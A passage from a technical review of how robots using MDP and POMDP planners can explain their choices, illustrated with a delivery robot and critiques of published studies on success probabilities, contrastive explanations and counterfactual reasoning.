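Here φ is 1 if the step completed the task and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets how far one step moves the estimate. With α = 0.3, the value Cruz and colleagues used, an estimate of 0.60 rises to 0.66 when the next step's estimate is 0.80. The robot must store one extra number for each action in each state. If it uses a neural network instead of a table, it needs a second network for these estimates.

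The cheapest method needs no extra memory, because it converts the action value Q directly:

P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q ÷ R) + 1)

R is the reward for finishing the task, σ is the probability that a move goes wrong, and the robot limits the result to between 0 and 1. Discounting shrinks a future reward by the same factor for each step, so the ratio of Q to R shows roughly how many steps remain. Cruz and colleagues chose a logarithmic curve that converts this number of steps into values similar to those from the other two methods.

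They judged the two methods that need less computation by how closely their results matched the counted episodes. The table below gives the typical difference (root mean squared error) for the three actions in the starting room when 10% of moves went wrong.

| Method | Extra memory | Typical difference from counted episodes | Estimate for a door leading out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted episodes | Grows with training, by the published estimate | – | 4.76% |
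| Learned alongside action values | One number per action and state | 12 to 13 points | 14.60% |
| Converted from action values | None | 7 to 8 points | 22.67% |

The last column is the most worrying, because people most need reliable numbers for actions that are likely to end badly. A robot that chooses a door leading out can succeed only if the move goes wrong, which happens 10% of the time, so its true probability of success cannot be above 10%. Two of the three methods give a higher figure, and the method that needs the least computation gives nearly five times the counted figure.

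Episode counts are also an imperfect standard, because they include the robot's early mistakes. A robot that failed its first 50 episodes and succeeded in the next 150 would report 75%, even if it now succeeds every time. Cruz and colleagues did not run the finished policy many times to find its actual success rate.

A more basic flaw in converting the action value is that the result measures distance to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, each further step lowers the figure by about 2.3 percentage points, so a robot certain to reach a goal 20 steps away would report a 54% chance of success. The formula is meaningless for the delivery robot, which is penalized for each minute it takes and earns no reward for arriving.

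### The trial with non-experts

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tested such explanations on people. They recruited 228 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 183 after excluding those who finished the twelve-minute survey in under five minutes. Each participant saw eight robot actions in four settings: an island divided into squares, the simulated rooms, a robot arm sorting objects, and a real Nao, a small humanoid robot, walking to a table. After each action, the robot gave either an action value or a probability of success, chosen at random. Participants rated each explanation from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

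Half of the actions came with a standalone explanation, which gave the figure for the action the robot had taken. The other half came with a counterfactual explanation, which gave the figures for that action and an alternative to explain why the robot had not chosen the alternative. The researchers counted people as non-experts if they rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10, and as experts if they rated it at 8 to 10.

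| Average rating | 84 non-experts | 22 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Action value, all | 1.94 | 7.33 |
| – standalone | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| – counterfactual | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability of success, all | 7.56 | 8.36 |
| – standalone | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| – counterfactual | 7.88 | 8.15 |

A gap of 5.6 points leaves little doubt that non-experts prefer hearing a percentage to hearing an action value. But an unexplained action value of 0.621 is a weak baseline. The trial did not include a plain reason such as "the table is on the other side of that room", which might have scored as well as the percentage without using any number.

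The evidence that participants preferred counterfactual explanations is weaker. The difference was 0.63 points for probabilities, and the published significance tests compare ratings only with 5, the middle of the scale, not with each other. The two forms also explained different actions. One counterfactual explanation compared a 0% chance with a 100% chance, which makes any choice look obvious. Cruz and colleagues report that non-experts' ratings varied less for probabilities than for action values, but the standard deviation in that group was slightly larger for probabilities (2.80 against 2.49).

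Participants rated usefulness without working with the robot or answering questions about it, so their ratings don't establish that they understood more. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) gave its 70 participants a harder test by asking them to identify what had caused an agent to fail. Some of the percentages in the 2022 trial were converted from action values, since 89.7% is exactly what the formula gives for 0.621. Participants found those figures useful but had no way of knowing whether they were accurate.

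### When a success probability gives the wrong reason

The delivery robot always arrives in the end, so "success" means nothing for it until someone sets a deadline. The choice of deadline then decides which plan looks best:

| Plan | Average time | Arrives within 2 minutes | Arrives within 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the short corridor | 4.4 min | 56% | 70% |
| Look first | 3.9 min | 50.4% | 81.4% |
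| Take the long corridor | 5.0 min | 0% | 100% |

Looking first is not the plan most likely to succeed for any deadline. For deadlines under five minutes, going straight ahead is at least as likely to succeed, and for deadlines of five minutes or more, taking the long corridor always succeeds. The robot looks first because doing so minimises average time. If it explained the choice by citing its 81% chance of arriving within six minutes, the figure would be correct, but it would not be the reason for the choice.

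A listener with a six-minute deadline would be right to object to the plan, because the planner is optimizing for a different goal. Better wording won't fix that, but an honest explanation ("I chose the plan that is quickest on average") lets them notice the difference and ask for the long corridor.

Some planners do use the probability of success. The one in *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) requires a minimum probability of mission success, and among plans that meet it, looks for those with low expected cost and high probability of success. Suppose the delivery robot had to arrive within six minutes on at least 80% of trips and otherwise minimised average time. Looking first would qualify because it meets the deadline on 81% of trips, and that would be part of the reason for choosing it. If the requirement were 90%, the robot would take the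 long corridor.

When a robot can fail outright, an average time is also ambiguous, because a failed trip has no clear duration. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), on damaged robots, records two numbers for each stretch of ground: the fraction of attempts that succeed and the time taken when they do. These numbers are meant for the planner, but a robot could also give them to people by saying, "I get across four times in five, and when I do, it takes two minutes." The paper also warns that its 5% risk target does not limit falls or failed missions, and that a robot that declined every mission would meet it. Anyone told "5% risk" therefore needs to know what the risk is of and how often the robot declines missions.

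### What the robot expects to happen

A probability of success leaves out everything that happens on the way. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, keep this information while the agent learns. For each action in each state, their agent stores a table H of how many times it expects to visit every state and take every action from then on. They call this table a belief map, although it concerns the future and is unrelated to the belief in a POMDP. The agent updates it with the same rule as its action values, but counts visits instead of rewards:

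H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. As before, γ makes later visits count for less.

If H and the action values both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit in H by its reward and adding the results always gives the exact action value. The sum and the action value both start at zero, and they stay equal because multiplying each update to H by the rewards gives the update to the action value. The map therefore accounts for the entire action value the agent uses to make its choice, which makes it more faithful than an estimated chance of success.

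Yau and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably reconstruct such a map from the action values afterwards. In their example, an agent can take either of two routes, each worth 2 in total, so nobody can tell from the values which route it will take. The proof applies to agents that keep only values, but a planner with a transition model, like the delivery robot's, can calculate its expected visits whenever someone asks.

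One of their demonstrations uses blackjack. With a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for drawing a card shows that the agent expects to keep drawing until it has a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as ten. Yau and colleagues added four end states to the game: going bust, and winning, tying or losing after the player stops. Since a game ends only once and later visits are not discounted, the expected number of visits to an end state is the probability of that ending. If the delivery robot had an end state for each kind of trip, the same method would produce its outcome table.

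The map can also show that an agent's expectations are wrong. One agent, trained on a small, fixed set of games, stopped drawing too early because it overestimated its risk of going bust. Simulating its play would show that it stops early, but not the overestimate that causes it.

The method works best for small problems that fit in a picture. The maps no longer match the action values exactly when neural networks replace the tables. Yau and colleagues did not test the maps on users. The maps also overlay all possible futures. In a taxi example, the early maps show several routes at once, and a viewer can't tell which stretches belong to the same journey.

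The method's explanations are called "intended outcomes", but a list of expected visits can include outcomes the robot does not intend. A robot that takes the short corridor expects some crowds, but they are not its reason for going that way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test in which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. Its example is a robot surgeon whose patient dies. Guaranteeing that the patient also died without surgery would not make withholding surgery as good a choice, so the robot did not intend the death. The test also gives a sensible answer for the delivery robot's pause. If the robot could get the camera reading without stopping, driving on would be at least as good, so it stopped to get the reading, and the half-minute delay was only a side effect.

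### How a plan can go wrong

Sometimes people want to know how a plan can fail. Engineers can check a plan against a requirement such as "the robot enters the human zone with probability at most 0.3". If the plan doesn't meet the requirement, the checking program produces a counterexample, which is a part of the planning model where the probability of failure exceeds the limit. Even small counterexamples are hard to read. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to turn them into sentences of the form "The robot [action] when [condition]".

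The program searches for the counterexample and its description together. It chooses an action for each state, and sentences to describe those actions, to use as few sentences as possible. The probability of failure from the starting point must still exceed the limit, and every state in the counterexample must have a sentence that describes what the robot does there. One sentence may cover several states.

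In a warehouse with nine cells, the program needs four sentences where a description of each state separately takes six:

- The robot moves south when north of the pick-up area.
- The robot moves east when west of the pick-up area.
- The robot moves north when in the pick-up area.
- The robot stops when in the human zone.

The program found three-sentence explanations in 1.4 to 32 seconds for warehouses of 100 to 2,500 cells and a limit of 0.1. An older method that looks for the fewest states timed out after an hour on the three largest maps.

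The four sentences are short, but they leave out the cause of the failure, which is that a move can go wrong. The only cell in the counterexample next to the human zone is the pick-up area, where the robot tries to move north, so it can enter the human zone only by slipping. If the robot follows the first and third sentences, it moves back and forth between the pick-up area and the cell above it, which gives it repeated chances to slip. Readers would have to work this out themselves without any probabilities, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether people can.

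An explanation with the fewest possible sentences can also leave out the worst failure. Suppose at most 10% of the delivery robot's trips may take longer than six minutes. Looking first breaks this limit, since 18.6% of trips take longer. The crowd accounts for 12.6% of trips, which is enough to prove the violation, so a minimal explanation could omit the shut door, which causes the longest delay. A better rule for this purpose would also include any outcome with serious consequences, even when the proof doesn't need it.

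*xSRL* (2024) chooses which states to show people by how dangerous they are. Its agents learn a separate risk estimate, and its user studies showed people how the agent behaves in the states where that estimate is highest. Someone who sees only these states could easily overestimate how common they are, so a robot using this approach should also say how often they occur.

### When a sound decision ends badly

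On 6% of trips, the delivery robot does everything right and takes 10.5 minutes. An explanation has to deal with people's tendency to judge a decision by its result, which Baron and Hershey found in a small group of students. A much larger repetition in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, confirms this tendency. Participants rated the physician's decision about the heart operation, again from −3 to 3. The average was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. In a later round, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The printed question appears to put the risk of death at 8% in the successful case and 2% in the fatal one, which would mean that people gave the safer decision the lower rating.

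It is less clear how this carries over to robots. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed an artificial agent less when its decision caused harm than when it took the same kind of risk and got lucky. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), which gives the sample as 513 people, links this result to a preference for blaming humans. It also describes an opposing tendency to judge machines' mistakes more harshly because people expect machines to be competent. Blaming a robot is also different from judging the quality of its decisions, since a person might not blame a delivery robot for being late but still conclude that it plans badly.

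People also struggle to find the step that went wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a task with several AI agents and delayed results. Participants often blamed the wrong actions for a failure and then changed decisions that had little to do with it. Someone waiting for a late delivery could similarly conclude that the robot should stop wasting time looking at doors.

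In a good account, the robot therefore names the step and reports what it knew when it chose. After a trip of 10.5 minutes, the delivery robot could say, "I went ahead because my camera showed the door as open, and the door is open about nine times in ten when it does. This time it was shut. Going ahead after an 'open' reading takes 2.7 minutes on average, compared with five by the long corridor." After a trip of 6.5 minutes, it should blame the crowd and add that it couldn't have foreseen the delay by looking at the door. If it took the long corridor because the camera showed the door as shut, it never learned whether the door was open, so it can't tell the listener whether the detour was necessary.

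If the robot tells people the odds before the trip, it cannot seem to be inventing an excuse afterward. The physician's ratings suggest that this probably won't remove the bias, and none of these studies tested whether an explanation makes people fairer to a robot.

People must also be able to challenge "bad luck" as an explanation. If the robot's figures are right, there is only about a 2% chance that in ten trips it will find the door shut three or more times after its camera reads it as open. When that happens, the robot should stop defending its decisions and tell people that its camera may be worse than it assumed. The plan could still be sound, because looking first is the quickest on average unless the camera mistakes more than about half of shut doors for open ones.

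## Explaining a choice by comparing it with an alternative

A person who asks why the delivery robot stopped at the door usually has another action in mind, such as driving straight on. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why this and not that?" by comparing the two choices. Describing only what happens when the robot looks first doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't show that driving on would have been worse. The planner has already compared the two choices, but only as totals, each of which adds up a great many possible futures.

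### The fewest reasons that prove an action best

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, make the total shorter by grouping those futures. As in the maps of Yau and colleagues, the value is a sum of expected visits multiplied by rewards, but Khan and colleagues count visits to whole conditions instead of single states:

V(s₀) = Σ λ(c) × r(c)

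The sum runs over the rewarding conditions c, and r(c) is the reward for c. The condition's *feature expectation*, λ(c), is the expected number of visits to it from the starting state s₀, with later visits again counting for less. A problem with millions of states may have only a handful of rewarding conditions.

The explanation keeps a set E of these terms. For each term it leaves out, the method assumes the worst, namely that the visits earn only the lowest reward in the model, r_min. The kept terms then guarantee a value of

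V_E = Σ (c in E) λ(c) × r(c) + Σ (c not in E) λ(c) × r_min

The explanation is *sufficient* if

V(s₀) ≥ V_E > Q(s₀, a) for every other action a

where Q(s₀, a) is the action value of a. It is *minimal* if no smaller set of terms passes this test. To find such a set, the program calculates what each term adds, λ(c) × (r(c) − r_min), and includes the largest first until the inequality holds.

For example, suppose the delivery robot can see that the door is open. It can justify taking the short corridor by saying only that the trip takes one minute four times in five. Even if every other trip took 10 minutes, the longest time in the model, the average would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 minutes, which is less than the long corridor's 5 minutes. The robot therefore doesn't need to mention the crowd.

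Looking first at a door the robot can't see is a closer decision, so it takes more terms to justify. If the robot includes only the 1.5-minute and 5.5-minute trips and counts the rest as 10.5 minutes, the average is 4.41 minutes, just worse than the 4.4 for driving straight on. The robot therefore has to include the 6.5-minute trips too, leaving out only the 10.5-minute trips.

The method always leaves out the worst outcome, because a condition with the lowest reward adds nothing to V_E. Khan and colleagues suggest that dead ends are still implicit in the explanation, as low-reward conditions that the best action rarely reaches. This is true when a condition has only two values, since "I avoid a collision 95% of the time" also gives the risk of a collision. When outcomes have more than two levels of reward, the listener never learns about the worst one.

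Khan and colleagues tested the method on a planner that recommends university courses and on one that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. The course model drew on the records of 14,000 students and had 117.4 million states, but its explanations needed only one term for 134 of 182 starting states and two for the rest. The handwashing explanations needed between two and six of 19 possible terms. Explanations were generally longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the course model, the second-best action had on average 46% of the best action's value when one term was enough and 81% when two were needed.

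The wording of the explanations is less successful than the selection of their content. One handwashing explanation gives the expected number of steps without a prompt as "about 12.71 times". A session can last 100 steps, so a caregiver might take this to mean one step in eight. But the model counts each step 0.95 times as much as the one before, so even a condition that held at all 100 steps would score only about 20. Khan and colleagues point out that one can read the discount as a 5% chance that the process ends after each step. On that reading, 12.71 is a true average, but for hypothetical sessions that usually end much sooner than real ones.

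Another template uses the phrase "as high as any other action" for a count whenever the recommended action leads by less than a factor of two. If one pair of courses gave the student an 86% chance of finishing the degree and the next best pair gave 50%, the explanation would make the two pairs sound tied.

In a study with 37 students, each student rated three generated explanations and two from human advisors. The students understood the generated explanations without further information in 59% of cases and believed them accurate in 76%, although they had no way to check. They disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those. The generated explanations alone were most convincing to 11% of students, the advisors' alone to 32%, and both together to 57%.

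Many students also wanted to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same terms for the student's choice. However, the program chooses those terms by how well they support the recommendation, so students may not see the advantages of their own choice.

### Reasons for and against

A fairer comparison also shows the drawbacks of the chosen action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into types that people can name, such as fuel, damage and treasure. Each action has an expected value for every type, and these add up to the action's total expected value. Subtracting one action's values from another's gives a list of reasons for and against choosing it, which the program draws as a bar chart.

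The delivery robot's average time can be split by cause in the same way:

| Average minutes per trip | Drive straight on | Look first | Saved by looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear run through the short corridor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Looking at the door | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Extra time for the long corridor | 0 | 1.24 | −1.24 |
| Delay from crowds | 0.70 | 0.63 | +0.07 |
| Delay from a shut door | 2.70 | 0.54 | +2.16 |
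| Total | 4.40 | 3.91 | +0.49 |

To shorten a long list, Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 1.74 minutes, and the saving at shut doors alone outweighs them. They then add the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every advantage they kept is necessary, preferring larger ones. Here that means adding the extra time for the long corridor.

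The shortened explanation would be, "Looking first saves me 2.2 minutes of delay at shut doors on average, but it adds 1.2 minutes because I sometimes take the long way." It leaves out the half-minute pause, which is the only part the bystander saw and asked about. A robot that uses this rule should also keep any item the listener mentioned.

Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that Khan and colleagues' rule for shortening explanations leaves them longer than necessary, because it assumes the worst about everything it omits. Their own shortening rule instead uses the disadvantages that the agent predicts.

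The parts also have to describe the policy that the robot follows. An older learning method, HRA, trains each part as if its own reward were the only one. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept moving into a wall. The cause was visible in its separate values. The value for gold was calculated as if the agent would go on to collect gold elsewhere, and the value for treasure as if it would collect the treasure, but no single policy did both.

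Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by using the combined total to choose the next action and updating every part for that same action. They prove that this makes the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in tables, but the proof does not extend to neural networks.

They also applied the method to a simulated moon lander, whose programmers had added small rewards for things like slowing down to help it learn. Near the landing site, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, these added rewards accounted for nearly all of its preferences. This matters to a developer because the lander might be maximizing the added rewards instead of trying to land safely.

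The chart still shows only averages, so it hides the fact that looking saves several minutes on some trips and nothing on most.

### Trade-offs between whole plans

A robot can compare complete plans instead of single actions. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) developed this approach in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* for a robot that crosses a building. The robot should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. Its planner combines these aims into one score by giving each a weight, and the weights determine how many extra minutes the robot will take to avoid a collision.

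To explain its plan, the robot looks for an alternative that does better on one aim, and repeats this for each aim. It sets a limit, such as a maximum travel time five minutes below that of its own plan, and solves the planning problem again with that limit. It considers only *Pareto-optimal* plans, which cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on another. The robot then describes what the alternative would gain and lose, and says that the gain is not worth the loss. For instance, it might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If no alternative does better on an aim, the robot says that its plan is already the best possible for that aim.

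If the robot accepted any improvement, it might present an alternative route that is only two seconds shorter, which would tell the listener little about its priorities. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask for a noticeable improvement but accept a smaller one if necessary. They don't specify how large a noticeable improvement should be.

The study analysed answers from 99 of the 106 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and three maps with a plan proposed by the robot. Participants had to decide whether that plan was the cheapest available at those prices. Half of the plans came from a robot with different priorities and were not the cheapest. Everyone saw the plan with its time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Half of the participants also received the contrastive explanation, with one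 to three alternatives.

The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues describe people with explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. Their statistical model implies the following chances for a typical participant and question:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
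|---|---|---|
| The robot's plan matches the person's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The robot's plan does not match them | 44% | 75% |

The benefit is substantial, especially in the second row, where people without explanations did worse than a coin toss. Confidence also rose, by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

It is less clear that the wording of the explanation produced the benefit. People in the control group had to find competing routes on the map and calculate the figures for each, while the others received some of the best competing routes with the figures already calculated. A plain table of alternatives might have helped as much, but no group received one. This hardly matters to a robot's designer, since people did become better at noticing that a robot had the wrong priorities.

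The method can only describe trade-offs that the planner evaluates. The delivery robot could present the long corridor as an alternative that always takes 5 minutes, compared with an average of 3.9 minutes for looking first. But it should not claim to have decided that certainty was "not worth" the extra 1.1 minutes, because its planner gives no weight to certainty.

### A search path drawn by the user

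The methods so far let the robot choose what to compare its plan with, or restrict the user to a single action. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) let the user draw an alternative on a map. They also deal with hidden facts, which Khan and colleagues had left for later. In their follow-up paper, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, Khan, Poupart and Black wrote that there was no obvious way to describe how often states are visited when nobody can observe those states directly.

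The robot averages over its belief. If it stands in a cell that contains the missing person with probability 0.04, that counts as 0.04 of a find. Adding up these fractions over time, and averaging over the readings the robot may receive, gives the feature expectation for finding the person. A policy's value is again the sum of its feature expectations, each multiplied by that feature's reward.

In the first of two simulated cases, a robot searches a grid of 25 cells for a target that doesn't move and could be in any of them. The robot receives a noisy reading when it is within one cell of the target and a noise-free one when it is in the target's cell. Finding the target earns 500 points, and visiting one marked cell of interest earns 3. The robot wanders through the middle of the grid and finds the target in the far corner. The user, who can now see where the target was, draws a path along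 two edges of the grid that visits the cell of interest on the way to that corner.

In that run, the user's path would have earned more than the robot's, 334.2 points against 270.2. But the robot did not know where the target was, so Kraske and colleagues compare the two plans over all 25 possible locations:

| Feature expectation | Robot's policy | User's path |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the target | 0.731 | 0.296 |
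| Visits the cell of interest | 0.036 | 0.684 |

Multiplying these figures by the rewards gives an expected value of about 366 for the robot's policy and about 150 for the user's path. The user's path would have a higher expected value than this policy only if the cell of interest were worth more than about 336 points, over a hundred times its actual reward. A robot could usefully tell the user this because it shows that a small change in priorities would not make the user's path the better choice.

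Kraske and colleagues propose a plain explanation in which the robot finds the target "about twice as often" as the user's path. That is not strictly what the table shows, because the figures are discounted. The two rewards from the single run reveal the discount factor:

- Finding the target after 12 moves earns 500 × 0.95¹² = 270.2.
- Visiting the cell of interest after 4 moves and the target after 8 earns 3 × 0.95⁴ + 500 × 0.95⁸ = 334.2.

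Both match the published rewards, so each move reduces a later reward by 5%. The user's path crosses 9 of the 25 cells, so it finds the target 36% of the time, not 29.6%. It reaches the cell of interest 84% of the time, not 68.4%. The published figure for the robot's policy gives only a lower limit, so the policy finds the target at least 73.1% of the time. That is between 2.0 and 2.8 times as often as the user's path. "About twice as often" may be right, but the table doesn't give enough information to confirm it.

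A robot can avoid the problem by calculating the counts both with and without discounting. The undiscounted counts give frequencies that people can understand, and the discounted counts show whether those frequencies account for the choice. Sometimes they will not, because discounting also favours speed. A planner might choose a policy that finds the target slightly less often but much sooner, and its explanation would then have to mention time.

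In the second case, the user asks why the robot did not visit a valuable cell in the far corner, eight moves away. No plan could include this visit, because the robot must keep enough power to return and its battery lasts only 12 moves. The robot's policy and the user's path therefore both score 0 for that cell. For finding the target, the robot's policy scores 0.550, and the part of the user's path that the battery allows scores 0.241.

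The best answer here is that the battery can't cover the trip. But a score of 0 doesn't establish this, because a robot that could reach the cell but never chose to would also score 0. Kraske and colleagues rely on someone who knows about the battery to write the explanation. The robot could instead check by planning solely to reach that cell. If even that plan has no chance of success, the robot can truthfully say the trip is impossible.

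### When the user's plan ignores new information

A drawn path is a fixed list of moves, while the robot's policy reacts to what the robot observes. If a reading suggests that the target is on the robot's left, the robot can turn left, but the user's path continues as drawn, even though most people would turn too. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that treating the user's path as fixed is a substantial assumption and that allowing for the user's reactions would probably improve the explanations.

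Assuming that the user's plan can't respond to readings makes the robot's choice look better than it should. The gap between 0.731 and 0.296 comes partly from this assumption and partly from the route. An explanation that mentions only the total gap could persuade users that they chose a poor direction, even if the only problem is that the line they drew can't respond to readings.

One remedy is to add a comparison in which the robot follows the user's path for the first few moves and then follows its own planner. This favors the user's path, because the planner makes the later decisions. If the user would react sensibly to readings, the true result lies between this figure and the one for the fixed path. When both figures are well below the one for the robot's own plan, the user's opening moves were worse.

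The comparison also depends on when it starts. Suppose the delivery robot's camera has just shown the door as shut, and someone asks why the robot is turning towards the long corridor. At the start of the trip, a fixed plan to look and then take the short corridor would have averaged 4.9 minutes, against 3.9 for the robot's plan. After the reading, the short corridor averages 8.2 minutes and the long one 5. The later figures explain the turn because they are based on what the robot knew when it turned.

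Kraske and colleagues did not test their explanations on users, and they left the translation from numbers into sentences for future work.

### Why the robot stopped to look

A robot following a fixed plan gains nothing from looking, because it will do the same thing whatever the camera shows. Looking is worthwhile only if at least one possible reading would change what the robot does next. To explain an information-gathering action, the robot should therefore say which reading would change its next action and what it would do instead.

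For the delivery robot, the calculation is easiest to follow over 100 trips. The robot looks every time, which takes 50 minutes in all. On 69 trips the camera shows an open door and the robot does what it would have done anyway. On the other 31 it switches to the long corridor:

- On 24 of these trips the door really is shut, and the switch saves 5 minutes each time, or 120 minutes in total.
- On the other 7 trips the door is open, and the switch costs 3 minutes on average, or 21 minutes in total.

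The switches save 99 minutes overall, and the looks take 50 minutes. The net saving of 49 minutes accounts for the whole difference between 4.4 and 3.9 minutes per trip. The robot could say, "About three times in ten, I go the other way after this check, and that saves more time than the checks take."

The explanation is most useful on the 69 trips when nothing changes, because a bystander sees the robot stop for half a minute and then continue as before. The robot can also say what it would have done after the other reading: "The door looks open, so I'm going ahead. If it had looked shut, I would have gone round."

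The robot can also explain how much more or less sure it would have to be to act differently. In this model, it looks when it estimates a 41% to 81% chance that the door is open. Above that range it drives straight on, and below it takes the long corridor without looking. The explanation "I'm only 70% sure the door is open, and I'd need to be over 80% sure to skip the check" is faithful to the planner and requires only a few extra calculations. In his review of papers up to 2024, Saulières notes that this kind of explanation, found by changing the input until the decision changes, is under-represented in work on agents that learn by trial and error.

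### What would have happened otherwise

After a trip, people may instead ask how long it would have taken without the stop. Suppose the camera showed an open door, and the robot went ahead, met a crowd and took 6.5 minutes. The short corridor averages 2 minutes when the door is open, but that average includes trips without a crowd. The question is about this trip, so the answer is 6 minutes if the same crowd would have been in the way.

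The robot should therefore hold fixed everything that the alternative action would not have changed. This is easy for the door, because looking at it does not open or shut it. For random outcomes, the robot needs a definition of "the same luck", which the transition model doesn't provide. The model gives the chance of a crowd for each action separately, without linking what happens under one action to what would have happened under another.

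A *structural causal model* treats the next state as a fixed function of the present state, the action and a hidden random quantity u, which represents all the chance involved. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) applies such models to POMDPs. To estimate what another action would have led to, the program works out which values of u are compatible with what happened, then changes the action and runs the function again with those values.

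The difficulty is that many causal models fit the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag give an example with two actions and four possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A model can represent chance by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and giving each outcome a stretch of that range as long as its probability. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and outcome 2 happened, the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. Any number in that stretch leads to outcome 3 under the alternative action, so outcome 3 would have been certain. If the order is instead 1, 2, 4, 3, outcome 4 would have been certain. Both models reproduce the table exactly, so no amount of data could show which is right.

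Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves the chance of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called *counterfactual stability* that excludes such answers. It allows the result to change to another outcome only if the alternative multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the outcome that happened. In the example, this leaves outcomes 2 and 4 as possible answers.

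Oberst and Sontag also provide a model that always meets the condition. It adds a random score to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and selects the outcome with the highest sum. Drawing the scores from a Gumbel distribution makes each outcome occur with the right probability. To answer a "what if?" question, the program keeps only the scores that would have produced the actual outcome and then changes the probabilities. In the example, this gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would have happened again and a 23% chance of outcome 4. The model is plausible, but Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot confirm it.

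Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the same causal model to find which decisions most affected the result. Their program searches for the best alternative that changes at most k actions, with the luck held fixed. They applied it to records of 73 patients in therapy for depression, where each action was the theme of a weekly session. Other choices would have changed little for most patients, and the average result would have improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient, changing up to three actions would have improved it by 9.5%, mainly by replacing one technique with another when the symptoms began to worsen. A clinical psychology researcher considered that advice sensible.

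A robot could use this method to answer "Which of your decisions made you late?" But the search uses hindsight, so after a 10.5-minute trip it would identify going ahead at the door as the decision to change, even though that was the right decision given the camera reading. As after any unlucky trip, the robot would therefore have to add the information it had at the time. Tsirtsis and colleagues have not shown their explanations to the people who made the decisions. They also warn that the explanations' usefulness depends crucially on the causal model.

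Errors in the transition model also affect the answers. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on data that left out blood sugar and diabetes. The learned model wrongly predicted that the policy would do better than the simulated doctors. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would have lived under the policy. One such patient's full record revealed the mistake, because the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. "What if?" answers can help experts find faults in a model, but they would mislead someone who doesn't have the omitted data.

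A more cautious robot can report the range of answers from all the causal models that fit its probabilities, rather than choosing one model. How informative the range is depends on what happened. The delivery robot meets no crowd on 80% of trips through the open door. If it met none, the chance that it would also have met none without the stop is at least 75%. Crowds occur on 20 of every 100 such trips with or without the stop, so the robot could have met a crowd on at most 20 of the 80 clear trips if it hadn't stopped.

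If the robot did meet a crowd, the range runs from 0% to 100%, because the people may have been there all along or may have arrived during the half-minute stop. The range is least informative after rare events, which are the ones people are most likely to ask about. More observation would help more than a better formula. If the robot records when it first saw the crowd and which way people were moving, it may be able to tell whether it would have met them anyway. Without such a record, it should say, "I'd have taken six minutes if they were already there and one minute if they weren't, but I can't tell which."

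## Condensing a whole policy into rules, trees and examples

A caretaker who meets the delivery robot every day would find a short description of how it generally behaves more useful than a separate explanation for each stop, because the caretaker could then predict what the robot will do.

For an MDP, the robot can draw its whole policy as a map with one arrow in each cell. A POMDP policy doesn't fit on such a map because the robot's action depends on its belief, which nobody can see. At the same spot in front of the door, the delivery robot may stop to look, drive on or turn towards the long corridor, depending on what it believes.

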